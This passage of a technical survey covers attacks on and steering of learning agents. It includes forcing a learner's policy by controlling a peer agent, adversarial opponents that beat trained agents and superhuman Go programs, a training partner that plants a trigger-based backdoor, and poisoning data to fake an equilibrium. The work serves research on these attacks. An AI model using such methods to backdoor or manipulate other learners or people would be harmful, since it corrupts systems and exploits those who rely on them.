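| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | Neither | L in turn | T log L + L√T |
| Rangi and colleagues, no reward limits | A range for average rewards, and the noise level | One | √T |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | The features | One | T^(3/4) |

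The table omits constants and logarithms of T, and assumes learners whose own regret grows like √T. For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000. The omitted constants can matter more than this difference, because the last bound also grows quickly with the number of features and the length of an episode.

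## Can an attacker force a policy only by controlling another agent?

An attacker who edits rewards or transitions needs access to the learner's data or to the environment. Many learners compute their rewards internally, where an outsider can't reach them. But if the learner shares its world with other agents, the attacker may be able to take over one of those instead. Mohammadi and colleagues study an attacker who changes only the behaviour of a second agent, the peer, while the learner trains. The learner's rewards and next states depend on what both agents do, so changing the peer's policy changes the MDP that the learner faces.

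The attack cost measures how far the peer departs from its usual policy:

Cost = ( Σ_s ( Σ_a |π₁(s,a) − π₁⁰(s,a)| )^p )^(1/p)

Here π₁⁰(s,a) is the probability that the peer normally takes action a in state s, and π₁(s,a) is the probability under attack. The paper prints the exponents the other way round, but its proofs use this form. Switching the peer completely from one action to another counts as a change of 2 in that state. The attacker looks for the π₁ with the smallest overall change that makes the target policy beat every alternative by the margin ε.

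Controlling another agent is closer to an ordinary Stackelberg game than reward poisoning is, because the peer makes only moves that the game allows and the learner responds to payoffs it really receives.

### A matching game

In the paper's simplest example, the peer plays a or b, and the learner can play a or b or do nothing. The learner earns 1 if it matches the peer, 0 if it plays the other letter, and r, which is between 0 and 1, if it does nothing. The peer normally plays a, so the learner does too, but the attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

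If the peer plays a with probability p, the learner's expected reward is p for a and 1 − p for b. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, so doing nothing can beat both actions by ε only if its reward r is at least 0.5 + ε. The peer also has to randomise, because the learner would match a predictable peer and earn 1. An attacker who could edit rewards would only have to set r to 1 + ε, whatever its original value.

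With r = 0.7, the attacker's options are as follows.

| Margin ε | Cheapest mix of a and b | Cost | Share of the peer's moves the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% and 35% | 0.7 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 60% and 40% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | None works | – | – |

The last column assumes that the peer plays a whenever the attacker isn't in control. An attacker who controls 40% of the moves can use all of them to play b, which produces the mix in the second row.

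When r is below 0.5, the learner does better by tossing a coin between a and b than by doing nothing, whatever the peer does, so the peer cannot make doing nothing the best response. The threshold falls if the peer has more actions. With ten letters to match instead of two, the peer could play each with equal probability, and r would only have to be 0.1 + ε.

### Why it is hard to tell whether an attack exists

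With a single state, the attacker can use linear programming to check whether the peer can force the target policy. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this check is NP-hard with many states. The attacker may therefore be unable to find out efficiently whether any plan works, whereas in repeated games the hard part for a leader was finding the best plan.

It is easy to check whether a given peer policy forces the target policy. If the target policy visits every state, the attacker only has to compare it with policies that differ from it in one state, as when editing rewards directly. If the target policy never reaches some states, the comparison must also allow for the learner acting optimally in those states after it deviates.

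Finding a peer policy that passes the check is harder because of how the learner's score depends on the peer:

ρ = Σ_s μ(s) × (expected reward in state s)

where μ(s) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the learner spends in state s. The peer's policy affects both factors. If the attacker changes the peer's behaviour in one state to make the target action look better there, it may also send the learner to other states more often and upset the comparison in those.

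The proof uses this double role to encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Each 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, and each clause contains three statements about true-or-false variables, such as "x is true" or "y is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes at least one statement in every clause true.

In the game that encodes the puzzle, chance picks a clause and the peer picks one of its three statements. The learner then makes a choice:

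- If the statement is "x is true", the learner can take a sure payoff, or go to a room for x, where the peer's action decides what it earns. The target policy is to go to the room, and the learner will do so only if the room pays more than 1 on average.
- If the statement is "x is false", the learner can stop with nothing or go to the same room. The target policy is to stop, and the learner will do so only if the room pays less than 0 on average.

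The peer has one policy for the room, so the room's reward can't be both more than 1 and less than 0. A peer that forces the target policy therefore never picks "x is true" for one clause and "x is false" for another, and the statements it picks solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives the peer a policy that works. A fast test for whether an attack exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

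The problem is easy to solve if the peer affects rewards but not transitions, and the target policy visits every state. The μ(s) are then fixed numbers that the attacker can calculate in advance, and each condition is linear in the peer's probabilities. A standard solver can find the optimal attack or show that none exists. The same is true if neither agent affects the transitions, as in a repeated matching game.

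### How much the peer has to change

In the easy case, the attacker can start by finding the peer policy that gives the target its largest margin. If that margin is at least ε, an attack exists, and the attacker can make it cheaper by mixing in some of the peer's usual behaviour. In the matching game with r = 0.7, doing nothing loses by 0.3 against the usual peer and wins by 0.2 against a peer that tosses a coin. A peer that follows its usual policy 20% of the time and tosses the coin 80% of the time gives a margin of

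0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1.

This is the mix of 60% and 40% in the table. The paper's upper bound on the cost comes from the same kind of mixing, but it assumes that the changed part of the peer's behaviour is completely different from the original. The bound is therefore 1.6 here, twice the true cost.

The lower bound also applies outside the easy case:

Cost ≥ (1 − γ)/2 × χ / (R_max + γV_max)

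Here χ is the most the learner could gain, per visit to a state, by departing from the target policy there while the peer behaves as usual. χ covers only states that the target policy visits no matter what the peer does. R_max is the largest reward in magnitude, and V_max is the largest state value in magnitude when the learner follows the target policy and the peer behaves as usual.

If the peer shifts its probabilities in each state by a total of at most x, the learner's immediate reward changes by at most xR_max. Changes in where the learner goes next add at most γxV_max. Over time these effects can build up by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The 2 in the formula has the same source as in the bound for direct reward edits, but that bound doesn't depend on the size of the rewards in this way. A peer can only change how often the learner gets existing rewards, so it has less influence when those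 rewards are small.

The bound is weak when the learner gives future rewards a lot of weight. In the matching game with r = 0.7, the bound is 0.15 if the learner counts only the current round's reward, and about 0.002 if γ is 0.9. The true cost at a margin of 0.1 is 0.8 in both cases.

### Searching for an attack

Mohammadi and colleagues offer two search methods. The first, conservative policy search, needs a complete model of the environment. It calculates how often the learner would visit each state under the current peer policy and treats those frequencies as fixed. This turns the problem into the easy case, and a solver finds a slightly better peer policy. Each step changes the peer's probabilities only slightly, because a large change would make the frequencies badly wrong. The method recalculates the frequencies and repeats, then keeps the policy with the lowest attack cost that actually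 achieves the margin. On a laptop, 200 rounds took about 8 seconds in the smaller of two test environments and about 90 seconds in the larger.

The second method, alternating policy updates, uses neural networks and needs only a simulator. The attacker trains a copy of the victim alongside the peer. In each round, the copy trains against the current peer. The peer then learns to imitate its own usual behaviour while making the target policy score well compared with the copy's learned policy. A weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. The copy trains for five times as many episodes as the peer in each round, which keeps the copy close to a best response. The method does not guarantee that the target policy ends up ahead by ε.

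### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the first method in two small environments. One of them, Navigation, has nine states, and both agents choose left or right. The learner gains 5 when the choices match and loses 5 when they don't, and some states give a bonus. In six of the states, matching also makes the learner's move succeed 90% of the time, while a mismatch sends the learner to a random state. The peer normally goes left, and the attacker wants the learner to always go right.

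In Inventory, the learner manages a warehouse that holds up to nine items, and the peer sets customer demand. Each item sells for 10, and an order costs 4 plus 2 per item. Demand is normally a random number from 0 to 9. The attacker wants the learner to restock to seven items every time.

In the simplest attacks, the peer always goes right in Navigation and always asks for seven items in Inventory. Conservative policy search found attacks with lower cost. It also did better than a version that ignored cost and a version that took large steps. The large-step version was unstable in Inventory.

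Mohammadi and colleagues then made the learner less optimal by raising ε, from 0.01 to 0.09 in Navigation and from 0.1 to 0.9 in Inventory. This made the target policy harder to force, because it had to outperform other policies by a wider margin. The target also became harder to force when the attacker controlled fewer of the peer's moves, down to 80% in Navigation and 60% in Inventory. Both results follow the pattern of the matching game. The paper records an infinite cost where a method found no attack, but one may still have existed, since the search's success also depended on its settings.

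The researchers tested the second method in two Push environments. In the first, both agents move along a line, and the learner's task is to reach a goal. The peer normally goes to the goal and stays there. The attacker wants the learner to stop between 0.25 and 0.75 units short of the goal, and can use the peer to block the way. In the second, the agents move in a plane, where blocking is difficult, so the learner receives a penalty when it comes close to the peer. Here the attacker wants the learner to stay about 3 units from the goal. For each setting of λ, the researchers trained five peers and then five new learners against each peer.

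With a large enough λ, the trained peers forced the target more successfully than a peer that moved at random or followed a simple hand-written rule. They also usually departed less from normal behaviour, although on the line the hand-written rule departed about as little. Training a copy of the victim clearly helped on the line, but in the plane a copy that never learned worked about as well. A larger penalty for coming close to the peer made the attack more successful and let the peer stay closer to normal behaviour, because it gave the peer more influence over the learner.

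The attack only partly succeeded. The paper compares the learner's action probabilities with the target's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The plotted values range from about 0.4 to 1.2 on the line and from about 1.2 to 1.8 in the plane. The learners in the plane still kept almost the right average distance from the goal, so the attacker got roughly the desired outcome without producing the target policy. In Navigation, this method did no better than the simple alternatives.

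### Opponents that exploit a finished agent

The idea of attacking an agent through another agent's behaviour came from research on agents that were already trained. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes training-time attacks from test-time attacks, which aim to make a deployed agent perform badly. A test-time attack reverses the Stackelberg order because the victim's policy is already fixed and the attacker responds to it. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP and can look for a good response with standard reinforcement learning.

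In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked trained simulated humanoid robots by controlling only their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the trained runner, while an adversarial blocker won 86% with less than 3% as much training as the runner. The adversary never stood up, but lay in contorted positions that made the runner fall over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse against the normal blocker.

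Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

The same weakness appeared in much stronger systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games, yet lose to amateur players. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained adversaries defeated all of them.

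These opponents find mistakes that the victim already makes. A peer that attacks during training has to create the behaviour it wants, while the learner can adapt to what the peer does. This is harder, but the behaviour can persist after the peer is gone.

### A training partner that plants a backdoor

Developers often download ready-made agents for their own agents to train against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a downloaded agent can plant a backdoor in the learner, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The downloaded agent mostly plays normally, but now and then it makes an innocuous-looking series of moves that serves as the trigger. If the learner responds as the attacker wants, the downloaded agent plays badly for a while, so the learner earns real rewards for the response and makes it a habit. Later, any opponent who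 knows the trigger can set off the behaviour.

The attacker never alters the learner's rewards, observations or code. Its goal is also much narrower than that of Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker, because it tries to induce one short response rather than a whole policy.

With a trigger rate of 3% during training, about 57% of triggers later produced the planted response, on average across twelve results covering three games, two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. The lowest result was 31.4%. The highest was 91.3%, in a boxing game where an earlier attack that needed full control of the victim's training had reached 93.6%. The newer attack worked better on networks with a memory, which are better at connecting a response with a later reward. It worked less well in Pong, where a player can do well without paying much attention to its opponent.

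Liu and colleagues describe the 3% as the share of training data that the attack corrupts, but the actual share seems higher. In their pseudocode, 3% is the chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play. A trigger lasts four steps, so triggers would take up about a tenth of training, not counting the time the partner spends losing on purpose.

The paper also reports that the learner's training statistics look normal under attack. This claim is less convincing for one of the Pong learners, whose average score against an opponent that never used the trigger fell from 18.9 to 15.3. A developer who had a clean training run might notice the difference, but one who had only ever used the corrupted partner would have no baseline for comparison.

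Training against a more varied set of opponents didn't prevent the attack. Retraining against normal opponents helped only a little. In one game, 128,000 extra steps reduced the trigger's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

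## What changes when several learners are led at once?

When a leader has several followers, each responds to the others as well as to the leader, so the same commitment can lead to different outcomes. A leader facing one no-regret learner can get close to its Stackelberg value by playing the same mixed strategy every round, but D'Andrea (2022) shows in *Playing Against No-Regret Players* that this guarantee fails with two learners.

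In D'Andrea's example, one learner chooses the row and another chooses the column. The leader has only one move. Each cell lists the payoffs of the row learner, the column learner and the leader, in that order.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The learners want to match, and each gets 1 at either Top/Left or Bottom/Right. The leader's Stackelberg value is 1, because the definition assumes the outcome that the leader prefers. But learners who start at Top/Left have no regret and stay there, so the leader earns 0 every round. With one learner, the leader could usually break a tie by changing its lottery slightly. Here, each learner strictly prefers to stay at Top/Left as long as the other does, so a slight change wouldn't move them even if the leader had other moves.

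A leader that plans for the worst Nash equilibrium can still get less than it planned for. Suppose the leader instead gets 0 when the learners match, 1 at Top/Right and −1 at Bottom/Left. Every Nash equilibrium then gives it 0, because the learners either match or each toss a coin, in which case the leader's gains and losses cancel on average. D'Andrea describes two no-regret learners that cycle through Top/Left, Bottom/Right and Bottom/Left. Each earns 2/3 per round, as much as its best single action would have earned, and the leader averages −1/3. The cycle depends on tie-breaking rules that D'Andrea chose to produce it. A leader can't rule out such a cycle, but ordinary learners may rarely follow one.

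The cycle is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a joint lottery over everyone's actions in which no player, knowing only its own action, would gain by switching. When the row learner plays Bottom, it meets Left and Right equally often, so Top would do no better. The joint play of no-swap-regret learners always approaches the set of correlated equilibria, and D'Andrea uses the worst of these to define a new benchmark for the leader:

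v = max over x of [ min over Φ in CE(x) of u₁(Φ, x) ]

Here x is the leader's lottery, CE(x) is the set of correlated equilibria among the learners when the leader plays x, and u₁ is the leader's payoff. A leader who plays the best x in every round can average at least v, minus an arbitrarily small amount, against any number of no-swap-regret learners. In the cycling example, v is −1/3.

### Making the target dominant

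A leader who can change the learners' payoffs can remove this uncertainty by making each learner's target action its best one whatever the others do. The leader can then treat each learner separately. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, illustrate this with the volunteer's dilemma. Three players each decide whether to volunteer for a task that benefits everyone. A volunteer gets 0. A player who doesn't volunteer gets 1 if somebody else does, but if nobody volunteers, all three lose 10. In every pure equilibrium, one player volunteers and two free-ride, but the leader wants all three to volunteer.

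For M players, the designer gives player i a new payoff:

u′ᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a†) + (1 − d/M)ρ if i plays its target action,
u′ᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a†) − (d/M)ρ otherwise.

Here a† is the target outcome, d is the number of players who play their target actions, and ρ sets the size of the change. If another player switches to its target action, player i's payoff falls by ρ/M whether or not player i plays its own target action, so the target action is always better by (1 − 1/M)ρ. When everyone plays the target, d equals M and the payoff is the same as in the original game.

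The designer can also leave original payoffs alone where they already favour the target by more than this. With ρ = 1, the volunteer's dilemma becomes:

| Volunteers among the other two players | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoff for volunteering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original payoff for refusing | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| New payoff for volunteering | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| New payoff for refusing | −10 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

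A player now gets at least 2/3 less by refusing than by volunteering. If each player's total regret is at most 2√T after T rounds, each refuses at most 3√T times in expectation, and the three players together refuse at most 9√T times. The designer's cost is the total change to the payoffs that players actually receive. When one player refuses, the designer lowers that player's payoff by 5/3 and raises the two volunteers' payoffs by 1/3 each, a total change of 7/3. The cost per refusal is lower in rounds with more refusals, so the total expected cost is at most 21√T. That is 2,100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.21 per round, and 21,000 over a million rounds, or 0.021 per round.

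In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the players used a version of Exp3, saw only their own payoffs and learned more slowly than this. All three volunteered in 60% of rounds when the game lasted 10,000 rounds, and in 98% when it lasted 10 million. The average cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05.

This redesign doesn't raise the players' total payoff, although the paper presents it as benevolent. The target, in which all three volunteer, is fairer than the pure equilibria, but it gives the players a total of 0, compared with 2 when one volunteers and two free-ride. A better example of a benevolent designer is the paper's game of two farmers who share a pasture. Without intervention, each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. The designer gets each to graze 10, which raises their earnings to about 31.6 each. In the paper's hostile example, a mafia wants two prisoners to stay silent.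 Silence also halves the prisoners' losses, so they gain from the manipulation and the police lose.

The method needs room to raise and lower payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, a designer who wants one player always to choose Rock and the other always to choose Paper can't make losing worse for the Rock player. Ma and colleagues therefore start with a game in which the target outcome is a tie, and slowly move its payoff back to the real one. Against learners with regret of order √T, the total cost and the number of rounds that miss the target then grow like T^(3/4). To make the changes harder to notice, the designer can report only wins and losses, drawn at random so that they average to the intended payoffs. This worked about as well, reaching the target in 88% of 10 million rounds. But by then the Rock player would lose about 98% of rounds whatever it chose, and would surely notice if it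 looked back over its results.

### Faking an equilibrium in recorded data

An attacker may also be able to edit data before the learners see it. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) considers two learners who estimate a zero-sum game from a dataset and compute an equilibrium. The attacker wants a chosen pair of actions (i*, j*) to be the only equilibrium, because the learners might otherwise pick a different one.

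In a zero-sum game, a pair of actions is the only equilibrium exactly when each player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The attacker therefore needs to edit only records from row i* and column j*. It solves a linear program:

minimise Σₖ |r′ₖ − rₖ|
subject to R̂(i*, j) − w(i*, j) ≥ R̂(i*, j*) + w(i*, j*) + ε for every other column j,
R̂(i, j*) + w(i, j*) ≤ R̂(i*, j*) − w(i*, j*) − ε for every other row i,
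−b ≤ r′ₖ ≤ b for every record k.

Here rₖ and r′ₖ are the original and edited rewards, R̂ is the row player's average edited reward for a pair of actions, w is the learners' uncertainty about that average, and ε is the margin. The w terms make the target the only equilibrium in every game that the learners consider plausible. (The paper prints the reward inequalities the other way round, but its examples use this form.)

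Suppose a rock-paper-scissors dataset has one record of each pair of moves that includes Rock, and the attacker wants both players to choose Rock. With no uncertainty and a margin of 0.01, the attacker changes the two records in which Paper beats Rock so that Rock wins by 0.01, for a total change of 2.02. Setting every alternative to the worst possible reward would also work, but would require changes totaling 4.

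More data makes the attack more certain to work by reducing the learners' uncertainty. In a one-round game with records of every pair in the target row and column, an attack exists whenever w is at most (b − ε)/4. But more data also gives the attacker more records to edit. In matching pennies, the total change to the rewards averaged 1.06 with one record of each pair and 99.47 with a hundred. Making the target dominant, as in game redesign, required about twice as much change.

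The same method works in Markov games, in which the players' actions also determine the next state. The attacker then makes the target the only equilibrium in every state at every step, counting future rewards as well as immediate ones.

### Installing a mixed equilibrium

The attacker can't fake a mixed equilibrium in this way. Even a tiny change in the rewards usually changes the equilibrium mix, so no single mix is an equilibrium of every game the learners consider plausible. A designer who gives the players an exact payoff table doesn't have this problem. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, look for the smallest change to a zero-sum game's rewards that makes a chosen equilibrium unique and puts the game's value in a chosen range.

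In a one-round game with payoffs between −b and b, they prove this is possible exactly when both players mix over the same number of actions and the range includes a value strictly between −b and b. In a Markov game with H steps, the players must mix over equal numbers of actions in every state at every step, and the range must include a value strictly between −Hb and Hb.

The two players must use equal numbers of actions because the equilibrium has to be unique. Every action in a player's mix has to earn the same, and every action outside it has to earn less. Other mixes may also satisfy these linear conditions, and the equations determine a single mix for each player only if the numbers of actions are equal. The algorithm first finds the cheapest payoffs that satisfy the conditions with a small margin. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only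 equilibrium is the target, which makes the target unique with probability 1.

One example is a simplified version of the finger game Morra, with payoffs of 2, −3, −3 and 4 for the row player. In equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 7/12, and the row player loses 1/12 per round on average. The algorithm changes the payoffs to about 2.04, −2.86, −2.86 and 4, which makes the game fair and keeps the equilibrium the same. These changes total about 0.33, only slightly less than the total change from adding 1/12 to every entry, which would also make the game fair.

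A designer might pay once to rewrite the payoff table, or pay every round for the difference between the old and new payoffs for the actions the players choose. For a pure target, the per-round cost can fall to zero, because the designer can leave the target's payoff unchanged. In the Morra example, it can't fall below 1/12, because the average payoff has to change by that much. Wu and colleagues point out that a hostile designer may still prefer a mixed target, because most games have mixed equilibria and a pure one could make the players suspicious.

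### A leader who can only add payments

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies a benign leader who can pay learners but cannot cut their payoffs. The leader wants the learners to reach a particular equilibrium of the original game, and the average payment must go to zero.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader pays α to each learner who plays its target action, and 1 more if any other learner has departed from the target. In D'Andrea's first example, suppose the leader wants Bottom/Right. Bottom then gives the row learner 1 + α whatever the column learner does, while Top gives it 1 at most. If each learner's total regret is at most 2√T, each plays the wrong action at most 2√T/α times, and the average payment to each is at most

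α + 2/(α√T).

The best choice of α is √2/T^(1/4). The average payment to each learner is then at most 0.28 over 10,000 rounds and 0.09 over a million.

The standing bonus α is meant for targets that tie with some alternative. Bottom/Right has no such tie, because a learner who deviates from it alone loses 1. The leader could therefore drop the bonus and pay a learner 2 for playing its target action only when the other learner has deviated. Bottom would then earn 1 more than Top whatever the other learner does, and the average payment would be at most 0.04 over 10,000 rounds and 0.004 over a million.

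In both schemes, the bound on total payments keeps growing with the length of the game. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget B is enough in general. In their example, two learners stay in the worse of two matching outcomes unless the leader's offers give one of them a reason to leave. When that happens, they choose actions that make the leader pay out more than 1/2, and they go back once the offers stop. The leader can afford this at most 2B times, and the learners build up little enough regret to remain no-regret learners. With a budget of 100, the learners could spend all but about 10,200 rounds in the worse outcome, however long the game lasts.

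### What the leader can see

In a one-step game, the leader sees every action that matters, but in a game with several moves, such as poker, it may see only the moves players made and not what they would have done in situations that never came up.

| What the leader sees | Largest payment it needs in one round | Average payment shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| Every player's full strategy | Constant | T^(−1/4) |
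| Only the moves made | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) |

Over a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and T^(−1/8) about 0.18, before constants that depend on the game.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the stag hunt, in which n players do best if they all hunt a stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Suppose everyone is hunting hares. The leader wants to reward a player for switching to stag, but not to pay once everyone has switched, so it can pay only when that player chooses stag and the next one chooses hare. This happens 1/n as often as the player gives up a sure hare worth 1/2, so the payment has to exceed n/2. With 20 players that is more than 10, although no player can earn more than 1 from the game itself.

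If the target is a mixed equilibrium, the leader must also send the players private recommendations. Without these, learners may settle on a pure equilibrium whenever one exists, and the leader could move them away from it only with payments that never shrink.

The experiments used small versions of poker and Battleship, as well as a smuggling game and a ride-sharing game. The players learned with CFR+, a no-regret algorithm designed for games like poker, and the leader saw only their moves. In most cases, a constant cap of 8 or less on payments was enough to bring the players to the exact target. Higher caps worked faster but led to larger payments. These results are much better than the worst-case theory, but they are little evidence about learners that use other algorithms.

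### When the leader doesn't know the payoffs

The payment rules above assume that the leader knows the game. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how a leader without this knowledge can use payments to learn the payoffs of any no-regret learners. They contrast this with *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), where a leader that can use only its own moves can't always learn the payoffs without further assumptions.

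With a single learner, the leader lowers the payment for each action according to how often the learner plays it, and keeps the sum of the payments fixed. The learner moves towards the most rewarding action, which the leader then makes less rewarding, so on average the payments end up making all actions equally good. If two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the learner, the average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3, and the leader can infer the 0.6 gap in worth from the difference between the payments.

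With several learners, the leader measures one at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. It also sends each learner a private signal that marks the measurement as a separate situation, so that earlier payments don't distort the result. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of joint outcomes, but ten learners with two actions each have 1,024 joint outcomes. Having more followers also makes learning harder for a leader who can't pay. According to *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), if each of n followers has K possible sets of payoffs and the leader has L actions, the leader's total regret must be at least of order √(min{L, nK} × T).

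### Hostile and benign leaders compared

| Leader | Permitted edits | Possible targets | Budget | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigns a game in play | Any payoff, up or down | Any pure outcome | Total of order √T, or T^(3/4) if the target's payoff is at a limit | Needed if the payoffs are false |
| Edits a dataset | Recorded rewards | Any pure outcome, with enough data | One-off, but grows with the number of records | Needed |
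| Rewrites a zero-sum payoff table | Any entry | Pure or mixed equilibria | One-off or per round | Not needed, since players respond to the new table |
| Pays learners in a one-step game | Additions only | Equilibria of the original game | Total of order T^(3/4) | Not needed |

The budgets in the first and last rows assume learners whose regret grows like √T. A hostile leader can use a smaller budget by threatening cuts that it rarely has to carry out. A leader limited to payments can still make learners worse off. A single learner can always refuse a real, non-negative incentive and keep what it had, but it loses this protection when its reward also depends on what other learners do. Suppose two learners each earn 1 by matching on one action, 1/2 by matching on another, and 0 otherwise. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the same payment rule can move the learners from the better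 one to the worse one. As the payments shrink, each learner ends up with little more than 1/2, even though the leader never lied or took anything away.

The payer can also be one of the players. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that if the learners' total payoff in long-run play is lower than in some Nash equilibrium, at least one player can profit by using payments to bring about that equilibrium.

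## What happens when the leader is a seller, an employer or an adviser?

Sellers, employers and advisers often lead learners, usually legally. They choose their own prices, pay and advice, and do not alter the follower's records. A two-phase plan like the one in the two-by-three game also works in these settings. The leader first builds up an action's record and then benefits from it. Sometimes the follower gains too.

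### Selling to a learning buyer

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item's value to the buyer varies at random, and only the buyer sees it. The buyer's program keeps a separate record for each value. It is also mean-based, meaning that it nearly always makes the bid with the best total so far.

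In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of all rounds on average, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed prices are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which each earn the seller an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Now suppose the seller accepts only bids of 0, which get nothing, and bids of 1, which get the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that.

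| Buyer's value | Gain per purchase, first half | Gain per purchase, second half | Buys until round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 800 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 |

From round 600 to round 800 the buyer always buys, which earns the seller 200. In the last 400 rounds it buys half the time, which earns another 200, for a total of 400. When the value is 1/2, the buyer pays twice what the item is worth throughout the second half, because the gains from the free items still outweigh the losses in its record.

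With more bid levels, each cheap at first and expensive later, the seller can bring its revenue arbitrarily close to the item's average value, 600 here. The buyer then gets nearly every item but almost no benefit. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the buyer is willing to pay.

In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to stop buying at round 800, as it does with a value of 1/4. The seller's revenue would then fall from 400 to 300. Braverman and colleagues therefore give the buyer's program extra options of the form "bid as I would if my value were lower". Against a buyer using this program, the seller can earn at most a vanishing amount more per round than with the best fixed price.

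The proof relies on a similarity to truthful auctions, in which no buyer gains by understating its value. A learning buyer meets the same condition if, in hindsight, it would not have gained by acting as if its value were lower. No truthful auction with one buyer earns more than the best fixed price, so the seller can't earn more than that from this learner either. Later work calls this property strategic robustness. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) studies it for a buyer in first-price auctions, and *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies it for several bidders at once.

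A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that low regret alone doesn't protect a buyer unless the auction is restricted in some such way. But this precaution protects the buyer only partially. Suppose the winner pays its bid, and the seller accepts bids just under 1/2 from the start but bids of 1/4 only after round 400. When the item is worth 1 to the buyer, it keeps bidding just under 1/2 to the end, because a bid of 1/4 needs all the remaining rounds to catch up in total payoff. The seller earns about 350.

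### Paying a learning worker

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) consider an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The employer sees only whether a project succeeds, and pays the worker a share of the proceeds. In their example, a success is worth 1.

| Effort | Cost to worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
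| Hard | 1/2 | 1 |

A share of 1/3 is just enough to induce moderate effort, and 2/3 to induce hard effort. Either way, the employer keeps 1/3 per round on average, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

The employer can do better against a mean-based worker by paying slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. When the pay stops, hard and moderate effort each have a total payoff of about 100. The total for hard effort then falls by 1/2 per round and the total for moderate effort by 1/6, so the worker switches to moderate effort and continues until its total reaches zero around round 1,200. The employer earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, or 500 in all, while the worker gains 100 in the first half and loses it in the second.

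Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that if pay is always a share of the proceeds, the employer's best plan against mean-based workers is to offer a single share for a time and then nothing. The employer can find this plan quickly by comparing pairs of the shares at which the worker changes its effort. Planning against a learner is therefore much easier here than in general games. If the employer can also change how pay varies between several outcomes, more complicated plans may earn more.

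Whether the worker loses depends on what the employer would otherwise have offered. A mean-based worker ends up with about what the best single level of effort would have earned at the average share. In the example the average share is 1/3, at which the worker earns nothing, just as it would under a steady share of 1/3. A steady share of 2/3 would have given it 200. Guruganesh and colleagues say that the employer's extra profit comes at the worker's expense, but this is true only in comparison with the steady share of 2/3.

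The worker gains if the average share is higher than the share in the employer's best fixed contract. Suppose a success is worth 40 and the worker has three levels of effort besides doing nothing.

| Effort | Cost to worker | Chance of success | Smallest share that induces it | Employer's profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1/4 | 10% | 9 |
| Moderate | 7 | 1/2 | 60% | 8 |
| Hard | 23 | 1 | 80% | 8 |

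The best fixed contract pays 10%, which gives the employer 9 per round and the worker nothing. The best free-fall contract pays 80% for three quarters of the time and then pays nothing. The employer averages 11, and the worker averages 5 because the average share is 60%. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases are not rare. In one family of examples with n levels of effort, the employer's payoff improves by a factor that grows like n and the worker's by a factor that grows like log n.

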